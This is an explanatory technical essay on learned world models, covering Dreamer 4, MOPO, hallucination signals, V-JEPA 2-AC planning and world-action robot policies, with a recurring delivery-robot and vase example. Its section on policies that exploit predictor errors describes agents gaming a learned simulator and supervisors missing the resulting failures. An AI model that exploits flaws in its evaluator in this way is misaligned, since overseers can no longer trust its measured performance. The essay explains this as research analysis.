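*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduces Dreamer 4, a version of Dreamer rebuilt around a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Dreamer 4 learns from fixed recordings and never practises in the real environment. The main experiments used 2,541 hours of Minecraft play by paid contractors.

In the first phase, pretraining, a tokenizer learns to compress each video frame into a set of vectors called tokens, and a decoder learns to turn the tokens back into a picture. The engineers then freeze the tokenizer and train the transformer to predict a frame's tokens from earlier frames and actions. This phase uses no rewards or tasks and needs few recorded actions. When Hafner and colleagues supplied the actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, the model improved 85% as much on one measure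 of image accuracy as it would have with all the actions, and 100% as much on another.

The second phase turns the predictor into an agent. The engineers insert *agent tokens*, which carry the current task, such as mining iron ore. Small networks called heads then compute a policy and a reward from the transformer's output at those tokens, y_t. The policy head learns to imitate the contractors, and the loss is

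video-prediction loss − Σ_{n=0}^{8} log π(a_{t+n} | y_t) − Σ_{n=0}^{8} log p(r_{t+n} | y_t)

The third phase, reinforcement learning, freezes the transformer and adds a value head. The policy acts in simulated rollouts, and training updates only the policy and value heads. It raises the probability of actions that did at least as well as the value head predicted and lowers the probability of the others, regardless of the size of the difference. A further term, 0.3 · KL[π ‖ π_prior], keeps the policy close to a frozen copy of the imitation policy from phase two.

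### The one-way attention rule

A transformer combines information through *attention*, in which each token updates its vector with information from other tokens. In Dreamer 4, the agent tokens draw on all the others, but no other token can draw on them. The task enters the network only through the agent tokens. With the weights fixed, therefore,

p(o_{t+1} | o_1…o_t, a_1…a_t, g) = p(o_{t+1} | o_1…o_t, a_1…a_t) for every task g

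This rule builds the neutrality condition into the network's connections. Hafner and colleagues call the rule crucial for avoiding "causal confusion". For example, the robot's recordings might come from human drivers, some told to hurry and others told to be careful. A predictor given the instruction could forecast fewer broken vases for careful drivers simply because they usually brake near the table. If the robot then took the careful task but didn't brake, the forecast would be too optimistic. Without the instruction, the predictor has to rely on the frames and actions.

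The rule blocks only the direct path, and earlier frames and actions can also reveal what an agent is trying to do. For example, after a person playing inside Oasis, a rival Minecraft predictor, placed a few blocks, the model generated large structures that the player had never built. Hafner and colleagues call this "autocompletion". It may reflect the habits of players in the training data more than the current player's actions. They gave a human player 16 tasks inside each model, and the player completed 5 in the large version of Oasis and 14 in Dreamer 4. This is a useful test of a predictor's independence because the player wasn't the policy that Dreamer 4 had trained.

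During training, errors also travel backward from the agent tokens to the image tokens they draw on, so mistakes in imitating actions or predicting rewards change the weights that process images and produce the forecasts. Phase two allows these changes, and keeps the video-prediction loss so that the transformer doesn't lose its earlier abilities. Two copies of Dreamer 4 finetuned on different tasks could therefore have different predictors, even though neither predictor has access to its task.

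The effect may be small. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, reproduced Dreamer 4 at a smaller scale, with 350 million parameters, and continued its training for 30,000 steps with or without reward gradients entering the predictor. Averaged over 200 tasks, its rollouts were more accurate than repeating the last frame by 3.14 decibels with reward gradients and 3.01 without. Other measures showed no significant difference either. But this average is a poor measure of accuracy on rare events, and a predictor that had become optimistic about the vase could score just as well.

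Goals can also influence the world model through the choice of recordings. Half of Dreamer 4's training batch consists of sequences that accomplish one of the tasks, because these teach the policy more. Hafner and colleagues apply the video-prediction loss only to the other half, a uniform sample, to avoid what they call "optimistic generations". Suppose the owner counts a delivery as successful only if the vase survives. The vase would break on 30% of short trips in the uniform half and on none in the successful half, so a predictor that learned equally from both would forecast a 15% chance of breakage instead of 30%, even with a stop-gradient.

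Freezing the transformer in phase three sacrifices little performance. Hafner and colleagues report that training the whole network instead brings "small additional benefits" but takes more compute, and only works if the engineers keep applying the losses for video prediction, reward and the imitation policy. Without those losses, the components would stop working as intended. So the world model and the policy can keep their separate functions under joint training as long as each part retains its own objective.

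The frozen predictor was accurate enough that training inside it improved the policy in the real game. Over 1,000 episodes, the imitation policy from phase two made an iron pickaxe 16.9% of the time and never obtained a diamond. After phase three, the policy made an iron pickaxe 29.0% of the time and obtained a diamond 0.7% of the time. However, items in the player's inventory sometimes change without cause in the predictor's output, and its context covers only 9.6 seconds. A robot with the same limit could look away from the vase for ten seconds and then predict a corridor without it.

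### Policies that exploit errors

Training a policy inside a predictor amounts to searching for actions that the predictor rates highly, which can be overrated actions as well as good ones. Suppose a predictor rates 100 equally good plans, with independent normal errors that have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On average, the highest rating will be about 2.5 too high. Searching through more plans makes this worse, because a larger overestimate is more likely to be among them.

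The first clear case of a policy exploiting errors in a learned simulation was Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom controller, which did far better in simulation than in the real game. It could use the predictor's hidden state as well as its output, which gave it more ways to find errors. Adding randomness to the predictions helped because a trick that depends on one exact prediction stops working when the predictions vary.

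DreamerV3 instead defends against exploits by having its actor keep playing in the real environment, where an exploit that fails produces data that can correct the predictor. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, removed this correction. They trained DreamerV3 and four other agents on Pong, froze each agent's final predictor, and trained a new policy from scratch inside it. Pong scores run from −21 to 21. In the real game, DreamerV3's original actor averaged −5.5 and the new policy averaged −20.9. The other four agents originally scored between 17.7 and 20.8, and their new policies scored 29 to 40 points lower. Lu and colleagues trained each agent only once, but the pattern extended beyond Pong, with DreamerV3's new policy doing worse than the original actor in 23 of 26 Atari games.

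Lu and colleagues also let an independently trained policy play inside the frozen predictors. The ball disappeared, reversed direction without a collision or passed through paddles, whereas the rollouts looked consistent when the original policies played. A supervisor who tested DreamerV3's actor only inside its own predictor would therefore have missed these failures. DreamerV3's predictor and policy depended on each other much as MuZero's did, even though DreamerV3 trains its predictor to reconstruct every frame.

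One explanation from Lu and colleagues is that such a predictor only has to generate useful practice near the current policy's behaviour, while new data keep correcting it, so it doesn't have to be a reliable simulator. To test this, they froze the predictors of five agents partway through training and let the policies continue learning. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, a third agent showed a weaker effect, a fourth did not get worse, and the fifth showed no steady pattern, which suggests that continual correction explains at most part of the gap.

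Dreamer 4's policy also trains in a frozen predictor, yet it improved. At least two differences probably helped: the recordings come from human players rather than the policy's own practice, and the policy's loss penalises departures from the players' behaviour.

### Penalties for uncertainty

Researchers in *offline reinforcement learning*, where an agent learns from fixed recordings, often subtract a penalty wherever the predictor is uncertain. MOPO, a method that Tianhe Yu and colleagues published in 2020, replaces the reward r with

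r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

where u estimates the predictor's error and λ sets how much it counts. MOPO trains several predictors, each of which gives a standard deviation along with its forecast, and bases u on the largest. Other methods use the disagreement between the predictors.

Suppose the delivery robot's recordings contain almost no trips through a storeroom. The predictor forecasts that a delivery through the storeroom would take 2 steps, so its predicted value is 10 × 0.95² = 9.03. In fact, a locked door would force the robot to turn back, so the trip would take 12 steps and be worth 5.40. Let u be 1.5 per step in the storeroom and 0.1 per step in the familiar corridors, with λ = 1.

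| Route | Predicted value | Discounted penalties | Penalised value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storeroom | 9.03 | 2.78 | 6.25 | 5.40 |
| Short corridor | 8.15 | 0.35 | 7.79 | 8.15 |
| Long corridor | 6.63 | 0.64 | 5.99 | 6.63 |

The penalty makes the robot take the short corridor instead of the storeroom, even though the penalty still understates the storeroom's error. If λ is below about 0.36, the robot still chooses the storeroom.

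Yu and colleagues proved that if the penalty at every step is at least as large as the error in value that the prediction causes, a policy's penalised value never exceeds its true value. The storeroom in the table doesn't meet this condition, since 6.25 is more than 5.40. Engineers can't check the condition where they have no data, and predictors trained on the same recordings can agree on the same mistake.

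The uncertainty penalty keeps the policy in situations where the predictor's forecasts are reliable, whether or not those situations are harmful. The robot has driven down the short corridor many times, so its predictor is confident there, but the vase still breaks on three trips in ten. The owner still needs a reward or a safety rule that covers the vase.

### Hallucination in a reproduced Dreamer 4

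Hansen and Wang used their reproduction of Dreamer 4 to study where a predictor's errors come from. They define hallucination as output that looks plausible but no longer matches reality. They assembled 65,600 recordings (427 hours) for training and testing from 210 simulated tasks, such as moving robot arms, navigating mazes and playing arcade games. They kept 10 tasks out of pretraining.

Three kinds of hallucination have been found in learned world models. *Perceptual hallucination* happens before any prediction, when the tokenizer replaces an unfamiliar scene with a familiar one. In an unseen maze, it could put the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from the training data. In *action-marginalized hallucination*, the predictor largely ignores the action and generates a typical continuation. In *scene-diverging hallucination*, a rollout drifts into an impossible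 event, such as a Pong ball jumping back into play after a point. A planner or policy would treat all of these as real.

Hansen and Wang attribute the failures mainly to gaps in the training data, and they developed three warning signals that need no labels or extra training:

- The *round-trip residual*, ‖ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ))‖, decodes a predicted latent state into a picture, encodes the picture again and measures the change.
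- *Flow instability* uses the fact that Dreamer 4 generates a frame by removing noise in several passes, and measures how much its estimate of the finished frame moves between passes.
- *Inter-seed variance* repeats the prediction from different random noise, with the same past and action, and measures how much the results differ.

Hansen and Wang divided each signal by the amount of motion in the scene, because fast scenes raise all three. On about 9,000 unseen sequences from the training tasks, each signal had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with rollout accuracy. To test the signals as alarms, they calculated the probability that a failing case scores higher than a sound one, where 0.5 is chance. This was 0.87 to 0.89 for ignored actions and 0.92 to 0.94 for diverging scenes. The amount of motion alone scored 0.80 and 0.93, so the signals added much more for ignored actions than for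 diverging scenes.

These alarms would not catch everything a supervisor cares about. If the tokenizer gives an intact vase and a broken one the same code, decoding and re-encoding return that code unchanged, and the residual is zero. Inter-seed variance can also raise false alarms. It can be high because the predictor has learned too little or because the world is random, in which case even a perfect predictor would show the vase broken in some runs and intact in others.

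The easiest remedy is to change how often training uses each recording. The 20 largest tasks supplied 26% of the frames and the 20 smallest only 0.7%. When Hansen and Wang extended training and sampled each task, rather than each frame, equally often, rollouts became 0.88 decibels more accurate relative to the repeated-frame baseline, and the predictor became more sensitive to actions.

They collected 50 new recordings for each unseen task. One method used the round-trip residual as a curiosity reward. A planner looked for actions the predictor was likely to get wrong and carried them out. The table gives the average performance, from 0 to 1, of a planner that used the resulting predictor.

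| Data for finetuning on unseen tasks | Planner's score |
|---|---|
| None, after equal sampling of tasks | 0.276 |
| No actions taken | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | 0.325 |
| Expert policies | 0.362 |
| Human play | 0.362 |
| All sources combined | 0.390 |

A policy that acted at random in these tasks scored 0.118. Training on data gathered through curiosity brought the planner's scores within about 10% of those from expert and human data, without anyone demonstrating the task. Recordings of inactivity or random actions made the planner score lower than it did with no new data. Each score rests on only three episodes per task, so small differences mean little. The planner also replanned every 16 steps. A policy that trains for a long time inside the predictor has many more chances to find errors in it.

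Curiosity rewards an agent for going where its predictor is unreliable, whereas MOPO penalises it. Engineers can use curiosity to collect data without risk in a simulator. But in the office building, the robot would have to try the storeroom and pass the vase in unfamiliar ways, and offline training is partly meant to avoid such experiments.

Hallucination probably has other causes besides gaps in the data. Lu and colleagues trained each of their five predictors on the same fixed set of Pong recordings, with and without an extra reconstruction loss on the ball's pixels, and then trained a policy on the generated images. With the extra loss, the policy's average score in the real game rose from −19.2 to −13.4 for DreamerV3's predictor and from −9.6 to −1.0 for DIAMOND's. It rose by about 12 points for two other predictors and stayed at −21 for the fifth, which mainly failed to respond to actions.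 The ball was in the recordings all along, but the ordinary loss gave it too little weight. To add the extra loss, Lu and colleagues had to decide in advance that the ball mattered, and they note that the method doesn't naturally extend to physical rules that aren't tied to a particular region of the image.

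## Planning on an action-conditioned predictor with no learned policy

MuZero and DreamerV3 each train a policy alongside the predictor, and the policy's choices determine what experience the predictor learns from. Engineers can instead train a predictor on recordings, without a policy or any reward. While a robot runs, a planner searches for the actions whose predicted outcome best matches a goal that a person supplies. LeCun advocates this design. Assran, Bardes and colleagues built a prominent example at Meta, a predictor for robot arms called V-JEPA 2-AC (*V-JEPA 2*, 2025).

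### Training without reward

JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, a type of network that learns by predicting latent states instead of pixels. V-JEPA 2-AC consists of an encoder, which turns camera images into latent states, and an action-conditioned predictor (hence "AC"). Assran and colleagues trained the encoder first, on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid patches of each video and trained the encoder, together with a temporary predictor, to fill in the latent states of the hidden patches:

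loss = ‖P(E(x), m) − sg[Ē(y)]‖₁

Here x is the video with patches missing, m marks where they were, y is the complete video, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences. Ē is a copy of the encoder whose weights are a running average of the encoder's weights, and the stop-gradient keeps the loss from changing Ē directly. These two measures prevent collapse, in which the encoder gives every video the same latent state and the loss falls to zero.

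Assran and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor with about 300 million parameters. They used less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people had operated by remote control. An action is seven numbers, which give the change in the hand's position, orientation and grip from one frame to the next, a quarter of a second later. The loss is

(1/15) · Σ_{k=1}^{15} ‖P(z_1…z_k, a_1…a_k) − z_{k+1}‖₁ + ‖P(z_1, a_1, a_2) − z_3‖₁

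The first term measures the predictor's errors one step ahead. In the second, the predictor takes its own output for step 2, along with the measured position of the hand, as input for step 3. This trains it to predict from inputs that contain its own errors. Neither term contains a reward or a task, and the recordings include both failed and successful attempts.

### The cross-entropy method

The operator gives the robot a goal by showing it a photograph of the desired result, which the encoder turns into a latent state z_g. The cost of a sequence of T actions is the distance between the predicted final latent state and the goal:

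cost(a_1, …, a_T) = ‖P(z_now, a_1, …, a_T) − z_g‖₁

To find a sequence with a low cost, the planner uses the *cross-entropy method*:

1. Draw many candidate sequences at random, using a normal distribution for each number in each action.
2. Run every candidate through the predictor and calculate its cost.
3. Keep the few candidates with the lowest costs, known as the elites.
4. Replace the mean and standard deviation of each distribution with those of the elites, and return to step 1.

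After a fixed number of rounds, the planner returns the final means as its plan. The robot carries out the first action and the planner searches again, as in other forms of model predictive control.

Suppose the delivery robot has to line up with a doorway 8 cm to its left, and the cost is the remaining distance in centimetres. The planner starts by drawing six candidates from a distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5.

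| Shift to the left (cm) | −6 | −2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 14 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The two elites are 5 and 9, so the new mean is 7 and the new standard deviation is 2. If the next round draws 3.5, 5, 6.5, 7.5, 8.5 and 10, the elites are 7.5 and 8.5, and the mean reaches 8. The method needs no gradients and no previous experience of the task, but it has to make a prediction for every candidate, including the four it throws away each round.

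### Results on real robots

Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2-AC on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. They compared it with Octo, a policy trained to imitate recorded behaviour that outputs actions directly from the current and goal images. The table shows averages over ten trials per task in each laboratory.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
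| Grasp a cup / a box | 65% / 25% | 15% / 0% |
| Move while holding a cup / a box | 75% / 75% | 15% / 70% |
| Pick and place a cup / a box | 80% / 65% | 15% / 10% |

For the pick-and-place tasks, people supplied three photographs: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the final result. The planner used these as successive goals, for 4, 10 and 4 steps. To choose each action, it evaluated 800 candidates in each of 10 rounds, which took 16 seconds on one graphics card. Planning all 18 actions therefore took almost five minutes. The same search with Cosmos, a video-generation model, took four minutes per action with a tenth as many candidates, and never completed a pick-and-place task.

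Both times are for planning one step ahead. The number of predictions is the product of the candidates, the rounds, and the horizon, so planning five steps ahead would take V-JEPA 2-AC about 80 seconds per action with the same number of candidates. A longer horizon also needs more candidates, because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially.

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), a direct successor from Meta, plans further ahead with much more computing power. Its predictor has 8 billion parameters and was trained on recordings from 12 kinds of robot, including 6,692 hours with recorded actions. The planner looks five steps ahead and tries 4,096 candidates a round, so a search of ten rounds makes 204,800 predictions and takes several seconds even on a cluster of graphics processors. Given only a photograph of the final state, the robot grasped an object in 67%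 of trials, held it in the air in 50%, and moved it to a target in 27%. A policy called π0.5, which follows written instructions, scored 5%, 0% and 53% on the same measures. Zholus and colleagues caution that differences in training and in how the goals were given prevent a direct comparison.

### Reliance, neutrality and coverage

Reliance is this design's strongest point, because the agent chooses every action by comparing predictions and has no stored policy to fall back on. MuZero, which has one, performed nearly as well on most tasks without its search. But the predictions cover very little time. V-JEPA 2-AC's planner predicted a quarter of a second ahead in the timed tests, and RoboJEPA's predicts about one second ahead. If the delivery robot planned one step at a time, no rollout would reach the vase at step 2 until the robot had entered the short corridor. RoboJEPA's robot also carries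 out only two of its five planned actions before it searches again, so it may never carry out the other three.

The predictor is also neutral by construction, because the goal enters only through the cost function. Changing the goal photograph changes the plan but not the forecast for any given action sequence. Because the recordings include failures, the predictor avoids one cause of overly optimistic forecasts that Dreamer 4's designers had to guard against.

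The search can still bring back a bias, because it selects plans for their favourable forecasts. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *CriticJEPA*, using a simulated maze, a frozen predictor and a planner that improves its plans by following gradients. They carried out each plan and compared the actual remaining distance to the goal, in latent space, with the predicted distance. The predictor's forecasts were too optimistic by an average of 1.9 for recorded action sequences and 17.4 for plans produced by the search, where its forecasts no longer distinguished the better plans from the worse ones. After the first 10 gradient steps, the real outcomes hardly improved, while the predicted ones kept improving up to step 90. A supervisor who reads only the winning plan is therefore reading an unusually unreliable forecast, even though the predictor has never had access to a reward.

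Coverage is harder to judge. An encoder trained on a million hours of varied video is more likely to distinguish an intact vase from a broken one than MuZero's, which learns only what affects its reward, but it isn't guaranteed to. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) describes encoders that avoid collapse but still omit physical information that planning requires. Assran and colleagues, like LeCun, want the model to ignore unpredictable details, and whether a vase breaks may be one of them.

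Even with a perfect encoder, the loss can hide a risk. V-JEPA 2-AC and RoboJEPA make one deterministic prediction and train it on absolute differences. Suppose one number in the latent state is 0 for an intact vase and 1 for a broken one, and the vase breaks with probability 0.3. A prediction of x then has an expected error of

0.7·x + 0.3·(1 − x) = 0.3 + 0.4·x

which is smallest at x = 0. The best possible predictor under this loss forecasts an intact vase. A penalty of 6 for breakage, calculated from that forecast, comes to nothing, and the robot keeps taking the short corridor. In general, the loss favours the median outcome, so any harm with a probability below one half disappears. (Squared differences would give x = 0.3.) *VJEPA* (2026) proposes a version that models uncertainty over future latent states, which could preserve such risks.

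### What the goal image and the distance convey

A photograph of the parcel outside the right office also shows the lighting and the position of a chair, and the cost counts these along with the parcel. A small vase in the picture adds little to the cost, as it would to a reconstruction loss, and a vase outside the picture adds nothing. The cost also ignores everything that happens before the final predicted state. Zholus and colleagues' success criterion for the pick-and-place task has the same gap, since it counted any object that reached its target as a success, however often the robot had dropped it on the way.

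A learned reward can express things that a photograph can't, such as a penalty for breakage, but replacing the photograph with a reward does not by itself make planning reliable. *CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) ran the cross-entropy method on a model similar to Dreamer 4 and scored each rollout by its predicted rewards. On ten tasks from the training data, the planner averaged 0.175 on a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 1. Reorganising the latent state to separate what matters for reward from what doesn't raised the average to 0.199.

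Distance in latent space can also be a poor guide to progress. Singh (2026) examined a small JEPA in a simulated environment of two rooms joined by a door in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*. The latent distance between two positions rose with the real distance up to about 80 units, levelled off, and fell beyond about 120, so a planner could lower its cost by moving away from the goal. In 26 of 37 failed runs, the agent finished farther from the goal than it had started. The latent distance also did not reflect the wall between the rooms. Yet a simple linear decoder could recover the agent's position from the same latent states almost perfectly, which indicates that the problem was the planner's cost rather than the predictor's coverage.

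Search that looks only a few steps ahead often fails to reach distant targets, even with perfect predictions. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, tested planners on 16 simulated manipulation tasks, which took an expert between 16 and 53 steps. When they replaced the learned predictor with the simulator and had the planner search five steps ahead, the planner succeeded in 92% of episodes with a target five steps away and 41% with a target twenty steps away. With the learned predictor, it succeeded in 40% of episodes with the more distant target. Making the predictor 81 times larger did not extend its useful range.

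The planner picks whichever plan ends closest to the target, but good plans often begin with steps that bring the target no closer. *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a real robot arm had to move a cup aside before it could open a drawer. Moving the cup brings the drawer no closer to being open. A planner using V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in 3 of 20 trials.

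### How value functions and policies return

One remedy is to plan further ahead. For distant goals, Alrasheed and colleagues raised the success rate from 30% to 47% by extending the rollouts as far as the goal, which took six times as much computation. Planning toward nearby subgoals from an expert demonstration raised it to 76%, but someone has to supply them. Most designers instead train additional components that make the search shorter or better informed.

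Singh left the encoder and predictor unchanged and replaced only the planner's objective. A small network learned to estimate how many steps separate two recorded frames, and the planner minimised that estimate instead of the latent distance. Success on goals 100 steps away rose from 26% to 98%. Keeping the parts separate made this change possible, but the new part is effectively a value function. If reaching the goal earns a reward of 10, discounted by 5% per step, a plan that takes d steps has a value of 10 × 0.95^d, so the plan with the fewest remaining steps also has the highest value. Unlike MuZero's value function, this one takes the goal as an input, so a new goal photograph changes the agent's behaviour immediately. On another model with a less accurate predictor, planning with the learned step estimate succeeded only 34% of the time, against 70% with a simple distance between decoded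 positions, because the predicted latent states differed too much from real ones.

He, Hu and colleagues added upper levels that choose subgoals. An upper level uses a second predictor to forecast where the planner below will end up if it pursues a given subgoal. With these levels and practice on the robot, the arm opened the blocked drawer in 12 of 20 trials. On long simulated tasks, success rose from 11.6% to 50.7%, and the time per decision fell from 1.6 seconds to 0.12. But the second predictor, unlike the original, describes the agent as well as the world. If the owner gives the lower planner a penalty for broken vases, the planner will end up in different places, and the second predictor's forecasts will be wrong until engineers retrain it.

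A third addition is a network that proposes actions, which is a policy. Assran and colleagues had suggested training a policy inside V-JEPA 2-AC to give the search a better starting point. In CriticJEPA, a network learns from recordings to propose action sequences for a given situation and goal, and the frozen predictor only chooses among them. Choosing among 100 proposals left the agent closer to its goal than any amount of gradient search that Liu and colleagues tried. Alrasheed and colleagues had a predictor choose among eight actions from an existing robot policy, and the success rate on 16 tasks rose from 65% to 77%.

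Like MuZero's policy prior, proposals keep the planner near the actions that the predictor has learned about, which also makes the goal harder to correct. Suppose 99% of the recorded deliveries used the short corridor, and the proposals follow the same proportions. The owner then adds a penalty that makes the long corridor better, and the predictor forecasts the breakage correctly. The chance that at least one of eight proposals uses the long corridor is 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7%. In the other 92.3% of searches, the robot takes the short corridor because every proposal uses it. With 100 proposals, the chance of including the long corridor rises to 63%. Engineers who want corrections to take effect therefore need to include some candidates that don't come from the policy, even though the predictor will be less reliable for those.

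TD-MPC2 combines run-time planning with both a value function and a policy. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, evaluated it on 104 simulated control tasks and trained one agent with 317 million parameters to perform 80 of them. In the simplified form that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives for this family of agents, the loss has three parts:

loss = (r̂ − r)² + (Q̂(z, a) − y)² + ‖ẑ′ − sg(z′)‖²

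Q̂ is a value function that scores an action in a given situation, and its target y is the reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The last term is the consistency loss that some versions of MuZero also use. At run time, the policy supplies some of the candidate action sequences. The planner scores each sequence by adding the discounted rewards to the value of the final state, much as MuZero scores a path through its tree. The value function lets the planner use a short horizon and still account for what comes after it, which V-JEPA 2-AC's planning objective can't do.

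In exchange, TD-MPC2 gives up the neutrality of the reward-free design, because training on reward and value errors shapes the latent states its predictor uses. If the owner adds the penalty for breaking the vase, the engineers have to retrain the reward model and value function, and possibly the encoder and predictor too, as in the example of MuZero's merged vase. With CriticJEPA, they would keep the encoder and predictor frozen and change the cost function, although they might also need a proposer that suggests the long corridor.

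## World-action models: robots that predict and act in one network

V-JEPA 2-AC needed 16 seconds to choose an action because its planner had to predict the result of every candidate. A world-action model instead generates a short video of the near future together with the actions for that period, usually in one network, and the robot carries out those actions without a search over candidates. *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026), a survey, traces how prediction and action generation gradually came together in this design. Most builders start from a network that has learned to generate internet video, then train it further on recordings of robots.

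A world model takes an action as input, whereas a world-action model produces it as output. Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *From World Models to World Action Models*, write the second kind roughly as follows, where l is the instruction and H is the number of steps:

p(o_{t+1}, …, o_{t+H}, a_t, …, a_{t+H−1} | o_t, l)

The instruction influences both the predicted video and the actions. The video will probably show the short corridor if the owner tells the delivery robot to hurry, and the long one if the owner tells it to be careful. Neither video shows what would happen on the other route. The forecast therefore depends on the robot's aim, whereas Dreamer 4's attention rule keeps the task out of its predictions.

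### Six wiring patterns

These networks generate video and actions by *denoising*, which means starting from random numbers and removing the noise over several passes. Designers decide whether the network can use the unfinished video to denoise the actions during those passes, and whether it can use the actions to denoise the video. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish six arrangements in *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*.

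| Wiring | How video and actions depend on each other | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | Both depend on the current image, and neither draws on the other | Fast-WAM |
| Video-to-action | Actions draw on the predicted video | DiT4DiT |
| Action-to-video | The predicted video draws on the actions | GigaWorld-Policy |
| Bidirectional | Each draws on the other | Motus |
| Joint | One process denoises both together | DreamZero |
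| Interleaved | Video and actions alternate in order of time | LingBot-VA |

The simplest form of the video-to-action pattern uses two networks. The first generates a video of the task going well, and the second, an *inverse dynamics model*, infers which actions would produce that video. Engineers can train each network on its own data and watch the video before the robot moves. But as Zhang and colleagues point out, errors in the video carry over into the actions. *Agentic Robotics* (2026) adds that such methods work only when the robot can physically achieve the predicted future.

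Joint designs train video and action prediction in a shared representation, which can make the two more consistent with each other. Learning to predict one may also improve predictions of the other. In *Can World and Action Modeling Benefit Each Other under Unified Causal Training?*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a network called OneWM on a mixture of examples. In some, it received the recorded actions and had to predict the video. In others, it also had to generate some or all of the actions. They compared it with a version whose video branch could not use actions. On LIBERO-Plus, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks with altered cameras, lighting and layouts, OneWM's success rate was 59.3%, compared with 53.4% for the other version. On RoboCasa365, which simulates household tasks, the rates were 36.7% and 28.3%.

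Learning to generate actions in turn made OneWM's video predictions 0.5 to 0.6 decibels more accurate on three benchmarks. Cosmos 3, a model from NVIDIA, lost a little video quality under similar training, according to Su and colleagues. But the errors in imitating people's actions changed OneWM's predictor, and, as with Dreamer 4, a supervisor who looked only at average image accuracy could miss a new bias.

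Accurate predictions from a shared network don't indicate a good policy. When Su and colleagues supplied some or all of the actions in 70% of examples instead of 40%, OneWM's success rate on LIBERO-Plus fell to 38.0%, but its predictions stayed about as accurate.

A merged network can still predict the outcome of an action that a person specifies. OneWM does this by holding the supplied actions fixed and denoising only the video. *HWAM* (2026) describes an earlier system, Unified World Models, that switches between acting and predicting by using different noise levels for the video and the actions. In such systems, the predictor and the policy share the same weights and are separated only by the mode in which the network runs.

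### Dropping the video at run time

Generating video is slow, so some designers use it in training but leave it out of the finished robot. *Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong et al., 2026) describes a network with a video branch and an action branch. An attention mask lets both branches use the current image but prevents the action branch from using the predicted video. Training the network to reduce its video prediction errors still improves the features that the action branch uses. At run time, the network skips video generation and processes the current image once. It produces actions in 190 milliseconds, compared with 810 for a variant that generates the video first.

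The table gives success rates on RoboTwin, a simulation of two-armed robots, and LIBERO, the unaltered version of LIBERO-Plus.

| Variant | RoboTwin | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM, no video at run time | 91.8% | 97.6% |
| Video and actions generated together | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Video first, then actions | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| No video prediction in training either | 83.8% | 93.5% |

In a real towel-folding task, the variant that never learned to predict video succeeded only 10% of the time. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the main value of video prediction may lie in training. If so, removing it after training would barely reduce the robot's performance, and commercial pressure would favour doing so, even though a supervisor would lose the forecast.

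Later experiments showed that this conclusion holds only in environments similar to the training data. *iWAM* (Kapoor, Mark and colleagues, 2026) trained Fast-WAM and a video-first policy on DROID, a large collection of real robot recordings, using the same video network and action networks of the same size. It tested both policies in environments absent from the training data. In simulation, Fast-WAM succeeded in 9.2% of trials and the video-first policy in 96.7%. On real robots, the figures were 13.3% and 80.0%. When the robot had to put three blocks in a bowl, Fast-WAM placed at least one in 80% of trials but never all three. On the standard LIBERO tasks, however, the two policies were only about one percentage point apart.

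Kapoor and colleagues then kept most of the benefit without producing a video. Their video network turns noise into a future along a reversible path, so each noise vector corresponds to one future. They trained it to cover the whole path in a single step, in either direction. For each recording, the network converts the real future into its noise vector and takes one step back from there, and the action network learns from the internal activations of that step. At run time, the robot draws a new noise vector, and the video network takes one step from it. This policy, iWAM, succeeded in 93.3% of the simulated trials, with about a sixth of the video-first policy's delay. A version with a faster action network succeeded in 85.0% of the real-world trials.

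So in unfamiliar settings the robot needs information about a particular future, but that information can stay in a form that no person can read. Engineers could still recover an approximate picture of that future, because the same step also produces an estimate of it. However, the action network takes the activations as input, not this picture, and the picture might omit information that the network uses.

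The same experiments provide some evidence that joint training isn't necessary. On LIBERO-PRO, another altered version of LIBERO, Kapoor and colleagues compared joint training with a two-stage procedure that trains the video network, freezes it, and then trains the action network. Under four kinds of alteration, the video-first policy averaged 51.6% with joint training and 54.4% with two stages. Fast-WAM rose from 44.5% to 51.3%. On DROID, however, Fast-WAM did worse with two stages.

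### The same target as direct imitation

Predicting a future before acting resembles planning, but the resemblance can mislead. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, compared a policy that imitates recorded actions directly with one that first predicts a future and then infers the action. Let h be the history, a the next action and y the future. The direct policy learns p(a | h). The world-action model learns p(y | h) and p(a | h, y). To act, it draws a future from the first and an action from the second, so the probability of each action is

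Σ_y p(y | h) × p(a | h, y) = p(a | h)

which is exactly what the direct policy learned.

Suppose that in the recordings, people drove the delivery robot through the short corridor on 70% of trips, and the vase broke on 30% of those. A perfectly trained world-action model would predict a broken vase 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of the time. Only the short corridor led to that outcome, so the model would then infer the short corridor with certainty. The other 79% of the time, it would predict an intact vase and infer the short corridor with probability (0.7 × 0.7) / 0.79 = 0.62. The robot would therefore take the short corridor with probability 0.21 × 1 + 0.79 × 0.62 = 0.70, as often as the drivers did.

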